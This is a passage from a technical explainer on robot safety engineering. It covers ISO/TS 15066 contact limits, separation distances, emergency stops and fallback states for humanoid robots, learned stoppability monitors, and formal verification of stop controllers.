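For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values of 140 N for the force limit, 25 N/mm for stiffness and 40 kg for effective body mass. The 140 N limit applies to lasting pressure, and it doubles to 280 N for an impact of less than half a second. In the specification, the robot's mass is estimated as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg.

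The reduced mass is then 40 × 15 / 55 = 10.9 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s. At that speed, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of an apple falling one metre.

| Contact with the 15 kg arm | Force limit | Tissue stiffness | Body mass in the formula | Calculated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
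| Chest, clamped against a wall | 140 N | 25 N/mm | Immovable | 0.23 m/s |
| Forehead, free to recoil | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.18 m/s |

A person with their back to a wall cannot recoil, so the reduced mass becomes the whole mass of the robot. Zanella and colleagues object that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but still calculates the speed limit as if the body could move. For the chest, this gives a limit of 0.27 m/s instead of 0.23 m/s, and they find the largest differences for the neck, hands and arms. Their objection matters because clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

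The force limits come partly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The doubling of these limits for impacts is based on other work. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also puts the pain threshold for impacts at about twice that for pinching, but its own trial covered only two parts of the body.

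Even adults can feel pain from contact within the limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* measured pain starting at values below those in ISO/TS 15066, while the most pain that people could bear lay above them. The study describes the third quartile as the representative value, in line with the specification, so three quarters of the people measured would already feel pain at a limit set there. The contact would not necessarily injure them, and the study found minor bruising in very few of the participants who reached their pain limit.

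None of this supports a speed limit for children. Changing only the weight to a child's makes the result worse. Counting a toddler's chest as 8 kg instead of 40 kg raises the permitted speed from 0.54 to 0.78 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. A sensible limit would also need a child's pain threshold and tissue stiffness, which the Mainz study did not measure. A toddler is less than a metre tall, so an arm working at table height is more likely to hit the face than the chest.

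The calculated 0.18 m/s should not be treated as a permitted speed for contact with the head. ISO/TS 15066 does not double the limits for the skull and face, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reads it as ruling out any contact with the head while the arm is moving. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires a specific risk assessment for such contact. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of that edition treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe in a reduced-speed mode. The calculation does not support that rule, because it gives speeds below 0.25 m/s for both the forehead and the clamped chest.

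According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, after a revision that took nearly eight years. The separation formula is in Annex L, which is binding. The contact limits are unchanged and appear in Annex M, which is informative, although the binding text refers to it. The edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because the same arm may be safe when holding a foam block and dangerous when holding a blade. The standard excludes homes, so a maker of household arms who uses these figures has to justify them independently.

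### Choosing between distance and force

Separation takes up floor space. An arm with a reach of 0.9 m sweeps a circle of about 2.5 m². Adding 1.4 m of separation enlarges the circle to nearly 17 m², and using the child's 2.1 m instead enlarges it to 28 m², which is larger than most kitchens. Force limiting needs no extra floor space, which explains much of its appeal for small workshops.

With separation, the example arm can move at 1.0 m/s when nobody is near, instead of the constant 0.54 m/s it is held to under force limiting, but it stands still whenever somebody is inside the boundary. If somebody is inside 46% of the time, its average speed is no better than the force-limited arm's, even before counting the time lost in stopping and restarting. An arm that runs at 1.0 m/s when the area is clear and slows to 0.54 m/s when someone approaches would average about 0.79 m/s in the same traffic.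 This combination is usually the best choice for a busy workbench with blunt parts.

How fast an arm may move near people depends on which part of the body it could hit. For a Franka Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of about 1.5 m/s for contact with the chest, if the person cannot be clamped and the controller has the arm's effective mass for each pose. If the controller cannot rule out a blow to the face and uses the specification's simpler mass estimate, the limit falls to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s where clamping is possible.

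Padding can recover some of the lost speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision measurements in which a pressure-sensitive skin that triggered the stop allowed the arm to move at 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.13 m/s under the specification's clamping formula.

Force limiting is a poor choice for sharp or hot objects. A force of 280 N produces a pressure of 28 N/cm² when spread over a 10 cm² pad, but 2,800 N/cm² through a 0.1 cm² screwdriver tip. Zanella and colleagues give typical pressures of over 1,000 N/cm² for a needle and under 50 N/cm² for a foam ball. A hot pan can burn someone at any speed. For such objects, the designer needs to keep the robot and people apart, cover the object or give the robot a different job.

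One arm on the market is supposed to work both fast and close to people. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces what the company calls the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with such a certificate. Mantis says that the arm detects moving objects around it and adjusts its speed, that all its safety features meet PL d and that it can reach 10 m/s with a payload of 5 kg. SGS Fimko, the Finnish branch of a large testing company, issued the certificate, which is stronger evidence than a demonstration video.

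PL d is also the level that ISO 10218-1 requires of an arm this fast. The certificate covers the robot, not each workplace that uses it. At 10 m/s, the arm would cross its 0.9 m reach in 0.09 seconds, which is less than the reaction time in the example, so it can use that speed safely only when people are well away. The announcement doesn't give the detection range, reaction time or stopping distance, all of which a buyer would need to work out how far away people must be. A certificate for a factory arm also provides little evidence that the same technology will eventually make humanoids safe in homes, as Mantis expects.

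### When the stop works as designed

The scanner may never detect the person. A beam 20 cm above the floor can pass over a toddler lying on the carpet. An adult standing outside the boundary can lean across the bench until their head is next to the gripper, and an intrusion allowance of 0.2 m does not cover someone bending from the waist. The scanner can meet PL d in both cases, because the rating does not cover where it is mounted. A limit on contact speed still helps when the scanner misses someone, so it is worth keeping as a second layer even where separation is the main protection.

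The designer may also assume the wrong approach speed. Suppose a child runs at 3 m/s towards an arm whose boundary is set at 1.4 m for walking adults. Even if none of that distance is lost to the intrusion allowance or position uncertainty, the child reaches the arm after about 0.37 seconds. The arm is still moving at 0.3 m/s, so they meet at about 3.3 m/s, six times the adult chest limit. With the correct boundary of 2.1 m, the arm would have stopped, but the child could still run into it at 3 m/s, with only rounded edges and padding for protection.

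A stop can also trap someone. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes a case in which a robot finished its automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. Stopping on contact would have limited the force, but it would not necessarily have freed the employee. Locked brakes keep the arm where it is, and in a category 2 stop the motors hold it there. The chest limit for lasting contact is 140 N, about the weight of a 14 kg object. The Mainz researchers recorded the pressure at which pain began, but they did not measure how pressure affects someone who waits half an hour for help.

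To keep a worker from being trapped, or to free one who is, the designer can leave enough space behind the worker, let the arm back away after contact, or fit a brake release that a trapped person can reach. Each option needs checking. For example, an arm with its brakes released may fall on the person it was holding.

Finally, a stop may leave a dangerous object where it can injure someone. For example, a toddler might run into the kitchen while an arm is lifting a baking tray out of a 200°C oven. The scanner detects the child and the arm stops in time, but the hot tray is now level with the child's face. The robot has still complied with the separation rule, which applies only to movement.

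Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers approve a safe way to break off each stage of a task, then test it by withdrawing, at random moments, the robot's permission to act. If a child comes near when the tray is half out of the oven, the best response may be to push it back in. Once the tray is clear of the door, the arm might lift it out of the child's reach. The separation rule forbids both movements near a child, so the assessor must decide beforehand when moving is less dangerous than standing still. The safety controller would also have to know which stage the task has reached, and in a robot with learned software, that information usually comes from the learned policy, which designers kept out of the safety chain.

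## Stopping a robot that must balance

Cutting the power, the usual way to make a fixed arm safe, makes a two-legged robot fall. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless.

### Falling and freezing

A bystander has little time to get clear of a falling robot. If the factory humanoid, which is 1.81 m tall, is leaning 5 degrees when the power goes off and falls like a rigid pole, a rough calculation has it reaching the floor after about 1.3 seconds, with its head landing at about 7 m/s. A worker beside it who needs half a second to react can walk about 1.3 m before it lands, which is not enough to get clear because the robot can land up to 2 m away. A real robot's knees would fold, so it might land closer to its feet, but nobody can count on that.

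Keeping the power on and locking every joint doesn't help if the robot is walking. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that freezing a legged robot mid-stride may cause a fall, because the body keeps moving after the legs have stopped. In the simplest model of walking, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moves at speed v can come to rest only over a foot placed this far ahead of its centre of mass:

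d = v √(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call that spot the capture point. For a centre of mass 0.9 m high moving at 1 m/s, the capture point is 0.30 m ahead. If the front of the foot is only 0.10 m ahead, the robot can stop without another step only if it is moving at about 0.33 m/s or slower.

How long a walking robot takes to stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but it usually has to finish the step first if one foot is in the air. Ding and colleagues add that braking too hard can tip the robot over. A designer has to look for the shortest stop that keeps the robot upright, then set the safety distance for the point in the stride where stopping takes longest.

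At the Siemens work cell, the researchers interrupted communication with the Unitree G1 in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are far too few to establish a failure rate. The researchers put the worst-case response to a stop demand at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1.0 second for the robot itself to stop. That total is consistent with a radio delay of at most 39 milliseconds. The system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, and a delay that long would raise the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, compared with 0.8 m during the half-second stop of a fixed arm.

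### Choosing a minimum-risk condition

After a fault, a simple fallback controller takes over from the robot's normal one and brings the robot to a minimum-risk condition, a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "minimum-risk condition" from road vehicles, where it can mean being stopped at the roadside.

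| Response | What must keep working | If the power then goes off | Main remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled stop, then power off | Motors and balance control until the robot has stopped | It falls, unless its posture holds without power | Losing power too early |
| Standing still | Motors and balance control for the whole wait | It falls | A push, a flat battery or a software fault |
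| Sitting down | Motors and balance control until it is seated | It stays down | Trapping or tripping someone |
| Controlled collapse | Enough joints to guide or slow the fall | It is already down | Landing on someone close by |
| Wheeled base | Brakes | It stays upright on a level floor | Tipping with a heavy load held high |

Standing still is the simplest choice for a robot that will soon go back to work, and the Siemens cell uses it. But a humanoid left standing must keep balancing until somebody deals with it, whereas an unpowered arm stays safe overnight. Standing also requires power, and according to *Physical AI*, IEC 60204-1 generally requires an emergency stop to end with the power off. The standard allows exceptions if keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but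 that category applies only if the power eventually goes off, and they have not verified when or whether it does.

Sitting ends in a posture that needs no power, so it is better for a long wait, but it takes time. Suppose the factory humanoid needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and 1.5 seconds to sit. Someone walking towards it covers 2.9 m in that time, so the robot has to start responding while the person is still almost the width of the aisle away. In a busy aisle, it would spend much of its day sitting down and getting up.

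A controlled collapse is meant for when the robot can't stay up. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's 176-pound (80 kg) two-legged robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If that fails, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", in Mint's paraphrase. Falling straight down would spare someone standing a metre away but do little to protect a child holding on to the robot's leg. The robot may also need the failed knee to control the direction of its fall.

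A wheeled base avoids most of this. Yuzhe Qin, co-founder of Dexmate, told the same newspaper that his company's wheeled robot "will not fall" because the battery and electronics are in the base. That is nearly right, but a wheeled robot tips forward if it brakes harder than gb/h, where b is the distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of that centre. With b at 0.3 m and h at 0.5 m, the limit is a comfortable 5.9 m/s². If lifting a heavy bin raises h to 1.0 m, the limit drops to 2.9 m/s², and an ordinary hard stop could tip the robot. Its software can limit speed and braking before the lift starts, though, and the robot needs no software to stay upright once it is at rest.

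The right response depends on what has failed. *Physical AI* describes a fallback ladder, a ranked list from which the robot uses the first response that does not rely on a broken part. A humanoid that loses its network connection can still sit down, but one that loses its tilt sensor may not be able to sit under control, and a slowed collapse may be the best response left. Engineers have to verify each step of the ladder on the actual machine, including the switch from one controller to another.

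The right response also depends on where the robot is, which is harder to plan for. Suppose the home robot loses its remote operator at the top of a staircase while a toddler is holding its hand. If it stands still, the child could pull the 30 kg machine over beside the stairs, and if it sits, it may put its weight over the first step. The safest response is probably to let go and walk away from the stairs, but that requires working cameras and a controller that can detect both the stairs and the child. A fallback controller that uses only the robot's posture would respond the same way here as in an empty hallway.

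### How Digit's stop evolved

A standard safety measure for factory arms can create a hazard on a robot with legs. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell when communication with that controller failed. A well-designed fixed arm is harmless when it loses the signal, but a radio problem could make Digit fall on someone who had not come near a sensor or pressed anything.

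Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot to intervene if the main software made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which slows Digit under power before cutting it, and a control pendant for the customer's staff. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d. As at the Siemens cell, such a rating can't cover the balancing unless the balancing's failure rate is known.

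Agility concluded that all this was still not enough to guarantee people's safety, and kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers. In 2025 its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, told a conference that "zero" humanoids could safely share a space with people. She explained that warehouse vehicles stay safe by avoiding all contact, whereas customers buy a humanoid to touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025).

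Barriers work, but they take up space. According to Claims Journal, Agility's Daniel Diez told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 m². That is a good commercial reason to remove the walls, but it isn't evidence that removing them is safe.

Digit 5 replaces the walls with a series of responses. According to TecnoAndroid, when it detects a person at a distance, it moves aside or waits for them to pass, and if they come very close, it can fold its legs and sit. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* describes the robot slowing as the distance shrinks, then stopping, sitting or switching its motors off. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, presents this as a finer-grained alternative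 to a robot that shuts off and restarts.

The safety controller that triggers these responses relies on AI algorithms running on an Nvidia computer to detect people, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. Designers of fixed arms, by contrast, keep learned software out of the safety chain. If the algorithms mistake a crouching worker for a cardboard box, the safety controller won't trigger a response, however reliable its hardware is.

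Agility's *Built for the Real World* lists two principles for AI in safety functions: measure how well the models perform and how they fail, and keep checking them after deployment. To judge Digit 5's safety, a buyer would need to know how often it misses people, the distance at which each response begins and how long it takes to sit. The buyer should also ask about the sensors, which Velagapudi would describe only as a few different types of vision-based sensor. Glare or thick dust might therefore blind several of them at once. Agility also points out that Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent safety evaluation on a customer's production line, but that was before Digit 5 and its new detection system.

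### Predicting whether a stop will work

A fallback controller can only succeed from some states. Sun and colleagues ask which ones, for a Unitree G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down. Their minimum-risk condition is an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. They define the safe-stoppability of a state x as:

V(x) = probability that the robot reaches this stance within the time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limits, if the fallback controller takes over in x

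A state x counts as safe to stop from if V(x) is at least a threshold α. V is specific to one fallback controller, so an engineer who improves that controller has to estimate V again.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate it. They load a state into a simulator and run the fallback controller to the end. They label the state "safe" if the robot reaches the stance without a failure and "unsafe" otherwise. Each state gets only one trial. If the same state can lead to either result, a network trained on enough of these labels learns how often it succeeds, which is the probability the researchers want. A simulator suits this work because it can start a robot in mid-movement thousands of times without breaking it.

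Labels take time to produce, and the network learns nothing new from many of them. The researchers start with three recorded runs of the task and train a first version of the network. They check where it makes its largest errors, record three more runs, and take many samples from the stretches that resemble those where the errors occurred and few from the rest. Then they retrain and repeat. This form of importance sampling concentrates the labelling near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The method is named PRISM but is unrelated to the PRISM model checker, a formal verification tool.

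After 17 rounds in simulation, the network had been trained on 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs, and it recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. A network trained on evenly spaced samples from the same runs needed 12,564 labels to reach 89.2%. The method therefore needed about 42% fewer labels but was slightly less accurate. Another network, trained on 7,212 evenly spaced samples, recognised only 78.3%. Those samples came from just 30 runs, so part of that gap may be because they covered fewer situations.

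For the test on the real G1, the researchers trained the network on 33 recorded runs and tested it on five others. It correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe states. To get the correct labels, the researchers loaded the states that the real robot had passed through into the simulator and simulated stops from them. The figures therefore measure how well the network predicts simulated stops from real starting states, not how often the real robot would have stopped safely.

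Even with evenly spaced samples, about 35% of the states from the real runs were unsafe to stop from. If the simulator is right, pressing the emergency stop at a random moment would cause a collision or a fall about one time in three. The study describes unsafe states as rare, which is hard to reconcile with its own data. Most of the failures were collisions in which the robot stood still but its arms hit something nearby while moving to the set position. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so pulling the arms back along a safer path might prevent more harm than better prediction would.

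The researchers also want the network to trigger the stop itself, before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop. If the five test runs had the same mix of states as the training data, 1,000 states would include about 353 unsafe ones. The network would miss 21 of those and raise 194 false alarms, so it would trigger a stop in more than half of all states. Its correct alarms would also come too late, because a stop that starts in an unsafe state is going to fail. The robot needs a warning while a stop is still likely to succeed, but the researchers report that most outcomes in this task were nearly certain one way or the other, which leaves little room for an early warning.

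The floor can also make the predictions worse. In simulation, raising the friction cut the share of unsafe states that the network recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. With more grip, the feet no longer slide a little as the robot brakes, so it can trip over their edges. Unsafe states also became more common, rising from 30.5% to 36.8% of the total. Together, these changes raised the share of all states that were unsafe and missed from 3.4% to 9.3%. A rubber mat in front of a workbench could cause such a change, and the robot and its owner might not notice.

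### Does 99% accuracy meet SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that their network can meet the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2 because a suitable threshold raises its accuracy on unsafe states above 99%. The claim appears plausible because the best threshold in the study's table missed 0.62% of unsafe states, which looks like a value within the SIL 2 band of 0.1% to 1% failures per demand.

But sampled states shouldn't be counted as separate demands on a safety function, because the unsafe ones cluster where the robot picks the object up and puts it down, and samples taken moments apart show almost the same scene. Five test runs contain about ten of these pick-up and put-down phases, however many states the researchers extract. If the network gets one phase wrong, the robot may be unprotected throughout it.

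The rate per demand is also the wrong measure for a robot that has to stop often. Suppose a robot enters an unsafe state once an hour and the network misses 0.62% of these states. The robot would then have 0.0062 dangerous failures an hour, about 6,000 times the highest rate that SIL 2 allows. The G1's onboard computer has no safety rating. Even a perfect prediction would not help if the fallback controller then failed.

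At the threshold behind the 99% figure, the network also flagged 38% of safe states as unsafe. That threshold comes from simulation. In the real robot's runs, the network caught 94.1% of unsafe states and missed 5.9%, which is outside the SIL 2 range even if every state counted as a separate demand.

An assessor would also have to resolve inconsistencies within the study. The best accuracy is 99.73% in the text but 99.38% in the table. A higher threshold α makes the network more cautious in the equations but less cautious in the table, so an engineer who used the table's α in the equations would move the safety margin the wrong way. Even a small increase in α, from 0.47 to 0.57, lowers the accuracy on unsafe states in the table from 99% to 82%.

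In August 2026, five months after Sun and colleagues' study, Ding and colleagues reached a more careful conclusion that better fits the evidence. Three researchers worked on both papers. Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

### When the robot has to fall

Trying to stay upright sometimes makes things worse, for instance if the robot has to stop during a fast turn. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trains a G1 to choose between an upright stop and a slowed fall, in which the motors resist movement so that the robot sinks. One network estimates the chance that the stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been acceptable for the last five control steps,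 a tenth of a second. The check adds no delay because it uses steps from before the stop command.

In simulation, the upright stop succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate began to drop between 2 and 3 m/s. The researchers tested the choice on 16,161 stops from ordinary walking, 797 of which would have ended in a fall. The rule wrongly approved 31 of those 797, or 3.9%. On the less familiar human movements, requiring both networks to agree still let 18.5% of the failures through. A second model using the five-step check reduced this to 2.8%.

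The rule also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. Counting every kind of fall, the robot would fall 2,288 times with the rule and 797 times without it. The rule is worth having only if a slowed fall is much gentler than a failed stop, and the study does not cover how to design a good fall. Both networks also receive data only about the robot's own body, so a toddler at the robot's feet would not affect whether they select a fall.

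The researchers commanded a real G1 to stop near the riskiest moment of five different movements, 30 times each. They counted 3, 1, 1, 1 and 28 failures, ordered from the movement predicted to be easiest to stop to the one predicted to be hardest. The networks correctly predicted that the last movement would be by far the hardest, but even the one predicted to be easiest had a 10% failure rate. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred all these failures from the networks' own output.

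### The case against legs

In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, David Brandt, technology chief of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, recommends that industry avoid the balance problem by building each machine for its task. He calls the human body an evolutionary compromise, not a technical optimum. A power cut, a defect or a software error can make a balancing robot fall, which he considers a physical hazard if the robot weighs more than 30 kg. Preventing such falls may require PL e, which engineers have so far achieved only for narrowly defined jobs.

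Brandt's argument about complexity is weaker than it looks. He says that a machine's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, and that a typical humanoid has around 200 degrees of freedom (independent movements). If each had a 99.9% chance of working for a month without failing, the whole robot would have an 82% chance. The G1 in the studies above has only 29 degrees of freedom, so its chance would be 97%. Brandt also works for a company that sells robot arms without legs. His point about falling doesn't depend on the complexity argument or on his employer's interests, and the Siemens researchers, who have no competing arm to sell, describe the same hazard.

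Makers of humanoids reply that the world is already built for people. According to an NVIDIA page about Digit, rebuilding warehouses for fixed automation is slow and costly, while a humanoid can work in them as they are. Noble Machines makes a two-legged robot for construction sites, mines and other rough ground. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, defended it to the Wall Street Journal on safety grounds, saying that the greatest safety feature can be sending a robot instead of a person to work next to toxic chemicals or heavy machinery.

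Ding's argument is strong where the robot replaces the people nearby, because a fall then mostly damages the robot, but it weakens with each person who stays within reach. The warehouse argument mostly supports arms and height, which a wheeled robot can also have. A wheeled robot whose centre of mass is 0.3 m behind its front wheels needs a mass of only about 45 kg to hold Digit's full load of 22.7 kg 0.6 m in front of those wheels without tipping. Digit itself weighs 129 kg. Legs still have an advantage on stairs, over obstacles and where there is only a small patch of floor to stand on.

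## Proving the control logic and the learned components correct

A robot can fail to stop even when every sensor, relay and brake works, if the logic that connects them is wrong. Testers catch such an error only if they produce the sequence of events that triggers it. Formal verification checks every sequence that a model of the system allows. It works well for small controllers but mostly doesn't work yet for the large neural networks that control robots with learned behavior.

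### Checking a small stop controller

Suppose a designer wants to prove that a robot arm at a workbench stops within 0.5 seconds whenever a person is in the zone around the arm.

The designer first builds a model that lists the controller's states and the rules for changing between them. In the *work* state, the arm moves at full speed. The controller switches to *slow* when a sensor message reports a person near the zone, and to *stop* when a message reports a person inside. Once a message reports that the person has left the zone, the controller enters *restart*, takes 0.2 seconds to release the brakes and returns to *work*.

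The model also has to describe the surroundings. Here, messages arrive in order, usually after 0.1 seconds and occasionally after 0.2. Braking takes 0.4 seconds from full speed and 0.2 from slow speed. People can enter the zone only by crossing an outer strip, which takes at least 0.3 seconds.

Next, the designer writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "at every moment", and F≤0.5 means "now or at some moment in the next 0.5 seconds". The obvious translation is:

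G (person inside → F≤0.5 arm at rest)

This has a loophole. An arm that pauses for an instant every half second satisfies it, even if somebody stands next to it the whole time. The designer can close the loophole by adding a clock, c, that starts at zero whenever a person enters the zone:

G (person inside and c ≥ 0.5 s → arm at rest)

A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach. If no state breaks the property, the property holds in the model. Otherwise the program prints a counterexample, the exact sequence of steps that leads to the violation:

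| Time | Event | Controller | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The worker steps out of the zone | Stop | At rest |
| 0.1 s | The message that the worker has left arrives | Restart | At rest |
| 0.2 s | The worker steps back in for a forgotten part, but the message is late | Restart | At rest |
| 0.3 s | The restart ends | Work | Full speed |
| 0.4 s | The late message arrives | Stop | Braking |
| 0.7 s | The worker has been inside for 0.5 s | Stop | Still moving |
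| 0.8 s | Braking ends | Stop | At rest |

The automatic restart occurs a tenth of a second before the late message arrives, and the arm stops 0.6 seconds after the worker's return. The obvious formula would have missed this error because the arm was at rest when the worker came back and, once it started moving, stopped again within 0.5 seconds.

The designer can fix this by making *restart* lead to *slow* instead of *work*, and by allowing full speed only when the outer strip is also empty. The same sequence then ends with the arm at rest after 0.4 seconds, and nothing else in the model breaks the limit. A restart button, like the manual acknowledgement in the Siemens cell, would not remove the race by itself, because a second person could step in just as the first presses it.

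The last step is to show that the robot's code matches the model, because otherwise the proof covers only the model. Engineers can generate the code from the model, test the code against the same properties, or prove statements about the code directly.

### Three kinds of proof

| Method | What it can prove | Example for the arm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A property holds in every reachable state of a finite model | The arm is at rest once a person has been inside for 0.5 s | Each added detail multiplies the number of states |
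| Probabilistic model checking | The probability of an outcome, or a limit on it | At most one restart in 50,000 ends in a late stop | Somebody must supply every probability |
| Theorem proving | A property holds for unlimited sets of values | The arm stops in time for any message delay up to 0.3 s and any braking time up to 0.2 s | Experts often have to guide the proof |

The arm's model has perhaps a few thousand combinations of states and clock readings, which a model checker can check almost instantly. Ten more on/off signals would multiply that number by up to 1,024. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it forces them to leave details out of their models.

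A probability is useful when an error can't be ruled out. Suppose one message in 1,000 is late, and in one restart in 50 a worker steps back in at the wrong moment. If the two are independent, the uncorrected arm stops late once in 50,000 restarts. With 200 restarts in an eight-hour day, that is once in 2,000 working hours, or 500 times the highest rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows. The calculation is exact, but the result is only as accurate as the figures used. If one message in 100 is late, the arm stops late ten times as often.

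### A verified controller for a welding cell

The most complete demonstration of probabilistic model checking is in *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to a welding cell at a British company. An operator puts a workpiece on a shared workbench, and a fixed robot arm carries it to a spot welder, helps to weld it and brings it back. A laser range finder guards the area around the welder, and a light barrier guards the bench.

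The researchers wrote two requirements for each hazard, one for making the cell safe and one for resuming work. If the operator enters the guarded area while the machines are active, the welder switches off, the arm adapts its speed to the operator's distance and the operator gets a signal to leave. Work can resume once the operator has left. If the operator gets close to the welding spot while both machines are working, the arm must also stop, and work can resume only after a reset procedure.

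They then let software search for a controller instead of designing one by hand. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which the controller can choose between several actions in a state, and each action has a stated probability of leading to each possible result. Choosing one action for every state defines a complete controller, so the model contains all the candidates at once. The design tool in *YAP* (2020) turns the hazard analysis into part of this model. A requirement might then look like this:

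P≤p [F≤t operator burned]

A safety requirement can state that the probability of a burn within t steps must be at most p. The model checker PRISM tests whether a candidate controller meets such requirements. When there are many requirements to balance, a second tool, evoChecker, repeatedly combines and alters promising candidates. It keeps those that no other candidate beats on every criterion. The criteria include safety, productivity and nuisance to the operator.

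Gleirscher and Calinescu had already synthesised and verified controllers this way in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020). In the later study, the researchers also translated the chosen controller into a program and ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. They used the properties from the proof to judge randomised tests. They report that the controller kept the cell largely free of accidents and that more work got done, partly because the controller could resume some tasks automatically.

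These results come from simulation because pandemic restrictions limited access to the physical cell. The proof also needs probabilities for human and sensor errors, and it assumes that a person near the welder has a short time to get away before the sparks injure them. The study's minimum condition for a controller is weak, since the cell only has to have fewer ways of reaching an accident with the controller than without it. An assessor should therefore ask for the calculated accident probabilities and where their inputs came from. *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) later applied probabilistic model checking to a mobile robot working beside an operator, a case closer to robots that share an aisle with people.

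### Safe-ROS and what its proofs cover

An engineer can also leave the robot's main software unverified and prove only a separate stop function correct. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. The robot's navigation runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting a robot's parts.

The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The stop function's only rule is to send a stop signal and record that the robot has stopped if the laser scanner's shortest reading is below 5 cm. A small program between the navigation software and the wheels then replaces every speed command with zero.

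The researchers used a model checker on the stop function and proved this property:

G (too close → F stopped)

Researchers modelled the robot's stop function, a small program, in Dafny, a programming language with automatic proof checking. They proved that a stop request always produces a zero-speed command and that commands pass through unchanged when there is no request. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the stop function triggered so often that they had to adjust the navigation software, which supports including it.

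The theorem is much weaker than the requirement. The model checker could not handle explicit times, so "immediately" became "eventually", and a robot that stops an hour later would satisfy the property. "Too close" and "stopped" are also entries in the program's memory, and the rule writes "stopped" right after sending the signal, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. At 0.5 m/s, a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds would travel the whole 5 cm before it began to brake.

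The Dafny model and the working program also differ. In the model, a stop lasts until a message withdraws it. The working program, as the researchers describe it, lets the robot move again once no new stop signals arrive, so a broken connection would let the robot move instead of stopping it.

Both systems in Safe-ROS shared one scanner and one computer, so a single fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues want separate hardware in a final version. They warn that a stopped robot isn't necessarily safe, for example if it stops next to something hazardous. Safe-ROS is a useful pattern for separating the parts of a robot's software that engineers can prove correct from the parts they can't, but its proof so far covers only a few lines of logic.

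### What researchers verify in practice

Most published work concentrates on this kind of logic. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 use model checking, 24 use checks during operation and 18 use theorem proving. Some of these methods overlap, with 31 papers combining several approaches. Researchers typically describe a robot as a set of states and transitions and write the properties to be checked in temporal logic.

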